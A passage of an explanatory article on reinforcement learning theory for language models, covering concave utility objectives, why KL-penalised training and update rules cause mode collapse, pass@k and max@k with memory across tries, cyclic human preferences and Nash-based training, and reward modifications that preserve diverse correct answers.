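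Until recently, most of the theory covered only environments small enough to list every state. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) extends it to large state spaces in which a short list of known features describes the transitions. The agent doesn't know the environment in advance. In each round, it estimates the transitions and its own occupancy measure, calculates the slope reward, adds a bonus for parts of the environment it has rarely seen, and takes a policy-gradient step.

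If the agent collects fresh data in every round, the number of trajectories it needs to get within ε of the best score is proportional to 1/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. If it reuses old data, the number is proportional to 1/ε², but an additional error remains that depends on the kind of policy it uses. Halving ε takes 16 times as many trajectories in the first case and four times as many in the second. Lin and colleagues note that the best comparable results for ordinary rewards depend on ε in the same way, so a concave objective doesn't make the number of trajectories grow faster as ε shrinks.

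The result assumes a deadline, so it doesn't conflict with the impossibility result for temporal logic. The slopes of the objective must also not change too abruptly, so entropy needs a small correction near zero. The guarantee applies to a policy chosen uniformly at random from all those the agent used during training, and the final policy may be worse.

Bagatella and colleagues' algorithm returns a single policy instead. It first uses recorded data to train a family of softmax policies, one for each of many rewards, and labels each policy with a short list of numbers. When someone specifies a new objective, the algorithm tries different labels and keeps the policy with the best estimated score. It works in continuous state spaces, and the objective doesn't have to be concave. However, the guarantee is only that the family contains a near-optimal policy, and it assumes exact training.

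Liu and colleagues also train a single policy, for cases where the training objective may differ from the one that matters later. An opponent picks the objective from a permitted set that is worst for the policy. After K rounds, the method's distance from a stationary point, where no small change would improve the policy, is at most proportional to 1/√K. A stationary point may not be the best policy overall. They tested the method on exploration problems and a language model, while earlier experiments had used only small environments.

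None of these methods directly handles objectives that score each trajectory separately. For those objectives, Santos and colleagues prove that the search method described earlier can get as close to the optimum as desired, though getting closer takes more search.

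## What does this mean for language models trained with reinforcement learning?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) treat this process as an MDP in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. The reward comes at the end. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker often gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

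Because the state contains the whole text so far, a stationary policy already has all the memory it could use. Its choices can also depend on the time step, which is given by the length of the text. No state occurs twice in the same text, so any score for a finished text can be treated as a Markov reward on the last token. This holds only if the text records everything relevant. A user's unstated wishes are a hidden state, and a model that receives only the last part of a long conversation lacks the information in the earlier part.

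The classical theorem implies that a model can earn the highest expected reward without randomness, by always giving the same answer to the same prompt. But ten identical answers are of little use to someone who asks for ten hypotheses or ten opening lines.

If several answers tie for the top reward, any mixture of them is also optimal. The theorem is therefore consistent with mode collapse, where a trained model gives only a few of the equally good answers, but it doesn't imply that this will happen.

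Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries is right. In practice, researchers often find that reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, cites several studies with this result, in which pass@k sometimes fell below its level before training.

### The best policy under a penalty

Developers start from a base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text, and often add a penalty for moving away from it. Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) the trained model's. The objective is

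E[R(y)] − β × KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives R(y) = β log [π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the base model's probabilities cancel and leave

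β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only if π equals π\*. So π\* is the only optimal policy, and it is randomised.

Suppose the base model gives right answer A with probability 0.09, right answer B with probability 0.01 and a wrong answer with probability 0.90. Right answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the weight of each right answer by exp(4), or about 55. The weights are then 4.91, 0.55 and 0.90. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.77 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.14 for the wrong answer.

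| Penalty β | A (right) | B (right) | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | below 0.001 |

A stays nine times as likely as B in every row. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the base model with all wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. The penalty thus singles out one of the many policies that are always right.

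The optimal policy for β = 0.25 gives B at least once in ten tries with probability 0.59, compared with 0.10 for the base model. With rewards of 0 and 1, the exact optimum never makes a right answer less likely than it was under the base model. So if pass@k on a training prompt falls below the base model's level, the exact optimum cannot be the cause.

### What causes mode collapse?

**The objective.** GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that the penalised objective is itself to blame. From the formula for π\*, the ratio between two answers is

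π\*(A) / π\*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp([R(A) − R(B)] / β)

When the penalty is weak, even a small difference in reward makes the lower-scoring answer extremely unlikely under the optimal policy. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, an advantage of 0.1 in reward makes an answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference model. A model that collapses onto one answer in this case has correctly optimised its objective.

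If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. Weakening the penalty therefore never makes a rare right answer more likely relative to a common right answer.

The two effects can also oppose each other. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, GX-Chen and colleagues gave a common answer a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the preference switches from the common answer to the rarer one when β drops below about 0.13. In the simulation, the switch happened somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

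They then asked a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. They tried several penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most of these runs that number was 1, which the base model was already more likely to give.

The formula explains only part of this result. It predicts that a preference for 1 will persist, but not that it will grow. It also can't explain a run that ends with only 2s, because the optimum never reverses the base model's preference between equally good answers.

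**The update rule.** Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the growth of such preferences to expected reward itself. In their simplified model, each answer has an adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent on the expected reward then changes the score of answer i at the rate

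p(i) × [R(i) − average reward]

where p(i) is the answer's current probability. A right answer that is nine times as likely gets nine times the push. It becomes likelier still, and so its next push is larger.

If we apply this rule to the example without a penalty, the ratio of A to B rises from 9:1 to about 70:1 once the model is right 90% of the time, and to about 240:1 once it is right 99% of the time.

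Collapse depends on the optimisation algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that it is inevitable whatever the algorithm. The natural gradient method measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores. This removes the factor p(i), so the scores of A and B rise at the same rate, and the ratio stays at 9:1 until the wrong answer has gone. Both methods maximise the same expected reward, and both results achieve that maximum, so the update rule determines which one occurs. A penalty changes the objective so that its optimum keeps both answers.

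Sinha and colleagues show that exploration alone may not prevent collapse. They trained an agent on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group's average, and added an entropy bonus. The agent found both destinations early in training, but by the end it almost always went to the one with 35 paths. If it had chosen evenly among all 42 paths, it would have gone there five times out of six.

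**Too few samples.** Gai and colleagues point to another cause, which is that the algorithm can reward only the answers it samples. A right answer that it misses can become rarer than it was in the base model. In 16 tries, the base model in our example gives A at least once with probability 0.78, but B with probability only 0.15. If only A appears, the algorithm treats B as though it were wrong. With β = 0.25, the best policy for this mistaken reward gives B with probability 0.002, a fifth of its original level, and A is almost 500 times as likely as B.

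The formula for π\* assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers. Dymetman tests a case where it can't. A text consists of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is right if the first token equals the last. The trained model chooses the third token based only on the second, so it lacks the memory needed to represent every distribution over these texts.

Training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone when β = 0.1. The filtered model would give almost half of the probability to the six correct texts that aren't one token repeated.

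Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the restricted model. It can easily be right by repeating a token, and a small β gives being right far more weight than staying close to the base model. But the restriction can't explain why the output finally narrows from several texts to one. The same model could always begin and end with 0 and vary the middle token. It would always be right and would be closer to the base model than if it always wrote 000, so its penalised score would be higher for every β. Gradient ascent didn't find this policy. Dymetman also reports that with small β, gradient ascent from the base model leads to collapse even when the model can represent the filtered model exactly.

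KL isn't symmetric, so the direction of the penalty matters. The usual penalty, KL(π, π₀), is the reverse KL, and KL(π₀, π) is the forward KL. Many researchers call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it allows a model to concentrate on one good region and ignore others. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) link falling pass@k to this property and recommend other measures of distance. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame reverse KL for reinforcing the first good answer the model finds.

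GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to complicated ones. A language model is flexible enough to match a distribution with several peaks. For the forward penalty, they derive the optimum

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In our example with β = 0.25, this gives 0.70, 0.08 and 0.22. The ratio of A to B is again 9:1, and the model is wrong more often than under the reverse penalty.

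Experiments don't clearly favour the forward version either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that reverse KL works better than forward KL on mathematics with the model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It suggests this is because forward KL keeps more randomness than is useful for mathematical reasoning.

Some disagreements are about what counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for π\* to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer keeps a positive probability. This is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost never be sampled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the mode-seeking property helps to preserve a model's earlier knowledge. That claim is about what the model can still do on other tasks, and it could be true even if the model gives only one answer to each prompt.

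The objective alone can therefore explain collapse when rewards differ and the penalty is weak. When several answers are equally good, it explains why an existing imbalance persists, but the evidence suggests that the imbalance grows because of the update rule and the limited number of samples.

### When the model has several tries

Developers can also train a model to do well on the best of k tries. When answers are either right or wrong, the measure is pass@k. When rewards are graded, it is max@k, the expected highest reward among the k tries.

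When a model gets several tries at a prompt, chance helps if the model is unsure of the answer and its tries are independent. If it knows that X is the right answer, it can give X every time and succeed with probability 1, however many tries it gets.

Suppose X is right with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4, and nothing in the prompt shows which. If the model gives X with probability q on each of two tries, the probability that at least one try is right is

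0.6 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.4 × [1 − q²]

This is highest at q = 0.6.

| Policy | Success in one try | Success in two tries |
|---|---|---|
| always X | 60% | 60% |
| X with probability 0.6, drawn independently | 52% | 76% |
| the second try can see the first, and gives the other answer | 60% | 100% |

The randomised policy's success rate is 16 percentage points higher with two tries but 8 points lower with one, so a model trained for pass@k may be worse at pass@1. With five independent tries, the best q is about 0.52, which gives a success rate of 97%.

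Chance only partly makes up for the lack of memory between independent tries, as with other hidden states. Here, numbering the tries would be enough, since the model could then give X on the first and Y on the second.

Numbering the tries isn't enough in general. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, July 2026) works out how much memory max@k requires. In the paper, an agent makes K tries at the same task, each with a deadline, and remembers everything from earlier tries. It aims to maximise the expected value of its best return.

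They illustrate the problem with an agent that has two tries, of which only the better one counts. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.9, and a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.25. Otherwise, both give nothing. If the agent must fix its plan in advance, it does best to use each action once, for an expected score of 0.5875. If it can see the first result, it can start with the safe action, then take the risky one after a success or repeat the safe one after a failure. This raises the expected score to 0.6075, because failing at the risky action after a success doesn't lower the score.

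Poiani and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal, and that it needs only two facts about the past, besides the current state, the step and the number of the try:

- the best return from earlier tries
- the reward so far in the current try

In one example, each try begins with a random reward of 0 or 1, followed by a choice between a small sure gain and a gamble on a larger one. Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on both how well the current try is going and the score it has to beat.

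For any number of tries K, there are tasks where memory substantially increases the reward a policy can earn. As K grows, the best policy with memory can earn at least about 1.24 times as much as the best policy that knows only the state, the step and the number of the try. The paper compares this setting with systems in which a language model revises its earlier attempts. The result supports giving later attempts some information about earlier ones, but the abstract model doesn't show how large the benefit is for real language models.

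Finding an exactly optimal policy for this objective is NP-hard, even with two tries, because returns can take a huge number of different values. Rounding the rewards makes it possible to find a policy within any chosen error ε of the best in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the problem.

Learning is also harder, because an algorithm needs about K times as many samples to get within ε of the best policy as it would for ordinary expected reward. When success is rare, with a probability of around 1/K per try, a tiny difference between two actions adds up over K tries, so the algorithm has to measure that difference accurately.

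### When preferences go round in circles

Many tasks have no automatic checker, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. The usual method fits a reward to these comparisons, so that answers with higher rewards are more likely to be preferred. This assumes that the answers can be ranked by preference.

A group's preferences may not form a consistent ranking, even if each person's do. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences are not transitive, so no reward can score the majority's choice higher in all three pairs.

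A fitted reward hides the problem. Suppose a larger group has these preferences:

| Share who prefer | to A | to B | to C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B | 10% | – | 60% | 35% |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 50% |

When each pair is compared equally often, the standard method gives A the highest reward because A wins most often overall. A model that maximises this reward always answers A, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

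Nash-based methods drop the reward and treat training as a game between two models. Each model gives an answer, and its score is the probability that a person prefers that answer to the other model's. A policy solves the game, and is called a Nash equilibrium, if no rival can beat it more than half the time.

In a cycle, every fixed answer loses to some other answer, so no deterministic policy can be a solution. Here, always giving A or always giving C guarantees a win rate of only 40%, and always giving B guarantees 10%. As in rock-paper-scissors, the solution is to randomise. A model that gives A and B with probability 1/6 each, and C with probability 2/3, wins exactly half the time against any rival. Against A, for example, it wins

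1/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10% + 2/3 × 60% = 50%

C has the largest share even though A has the best average, because C is the answer that beats A.

As in other games, a deterministic policy is enough against a fixed opponent. But if each new version of the model gave the best reply to the previous one, the model would cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Training therefore has to average past versions or change the model gradually.

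The model doesn't need to randomise if one answer beats every other, because always giving that answer solves the game. When preferences form a cycle, the guarantee from randomising applies only to the average over many answers, so a person who receives A may still be among the 60% who would have preferred C.

### How to keep several good answers

Developers who want a model to give several good answers can make that part of the objective. Three recent methods do so by changing the reward.

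GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of rare good answers by just enough to cancel the base model's preference. They choose a common good answer z as an anchor, and give every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

R(z) + β × [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

In our example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to 1 + 0.25 × log 9, or about 1.55. The best policy now assigns a probability of 0.46 to each of A and B, and 0.08 to the wrong answer.

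In the test with random numbers, many runs with this method gave 1 and 2 almost equally often, with no loss of correctness. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts and counted the distinct ideas in ten answers to the same prompt:

| | Training reward | Reward from a different judge | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 10.9 | 1.17 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 14.8 | 1.32 | 4.0 |
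| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 15.6 | 1.28 | 3.9 |
| new rewards, reverse penalty | 15.4 | 1.45 | 4.1 |
| new rewards, forward penalty | 15.3 | 1.60 | 4.6 |

The new rewards slightly lowered training reward compared with RLOO, but improved the score from a second reward model not used in training. The reverse penalty's gain in distinct ideas is small, given a standard error of about 0.25. Another measure, based on differences in meaning, fell from 0.22 in the base model to about 0.19 with all four methods. Ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct ideas here, so collapse was much milder than in the test with two numbers.

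Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by the answer's frequency in the sampled group. If 12 of 16 samples give A and 4 give B, they divide A's reward by 0.75 and B's by 0.25. Without a penalty, learning then has a resting point where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward.

They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, and measured what share of those answers the model's samples covered. Coverage rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% on problems about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing 3D shapes from a top-down view, and from 9.5% to 61% on finding logical rules that fit genetic observations. These are the largest gains of the three studies.

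The method has drawbacks, though. If one answer earns a reward of 1 and another earns 0.5, their target probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an average reward of 0.83 instead of 1. The algorithm must also recognise when two texts give the same answer, which is easier for a graph than for an essay. The results also depend on group size. On the problems about cause and effect, coverage was 44% with groups of 16 samples but 26% with groups of 32, with all other settings the same.

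The third method addresses a weakness of rewarding randomness everywhere. Gai and colleagues found that a bonus for less likely answers helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Penalising less likely answers had the opposite effect on both tasks. The bonus spreads probability over rare wrong answers as well as rare right ones, so it is worthwhile only when a problem has many right answers.

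They therefore apply the bonus only to right answers, by subtracting c × log π₀(y) from the reward, where c sets the strength of the bonus. In our example with β = 0.25 and c = 0.125, the ratio of A to B falls from 9:1 to 3:1, and the best policy gives A, B and the wrong answer with probabilities 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. Their full algorithm also discourages rare wrong answers. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, it had higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO on every dataset, by up to 6.7% on competition mathematics.

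Changing the reward doesn't remove the model's limits. In Dymetman's three-token example, the restricted model can cover the filtered model's answers better if training minimises the forward KL from the filtered model to the trained one. But the resulting policy is right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model and nearly 100% for the collapsed one. A model that has no access to the first token can't produce all nine right texts without also producing many wrong ones.
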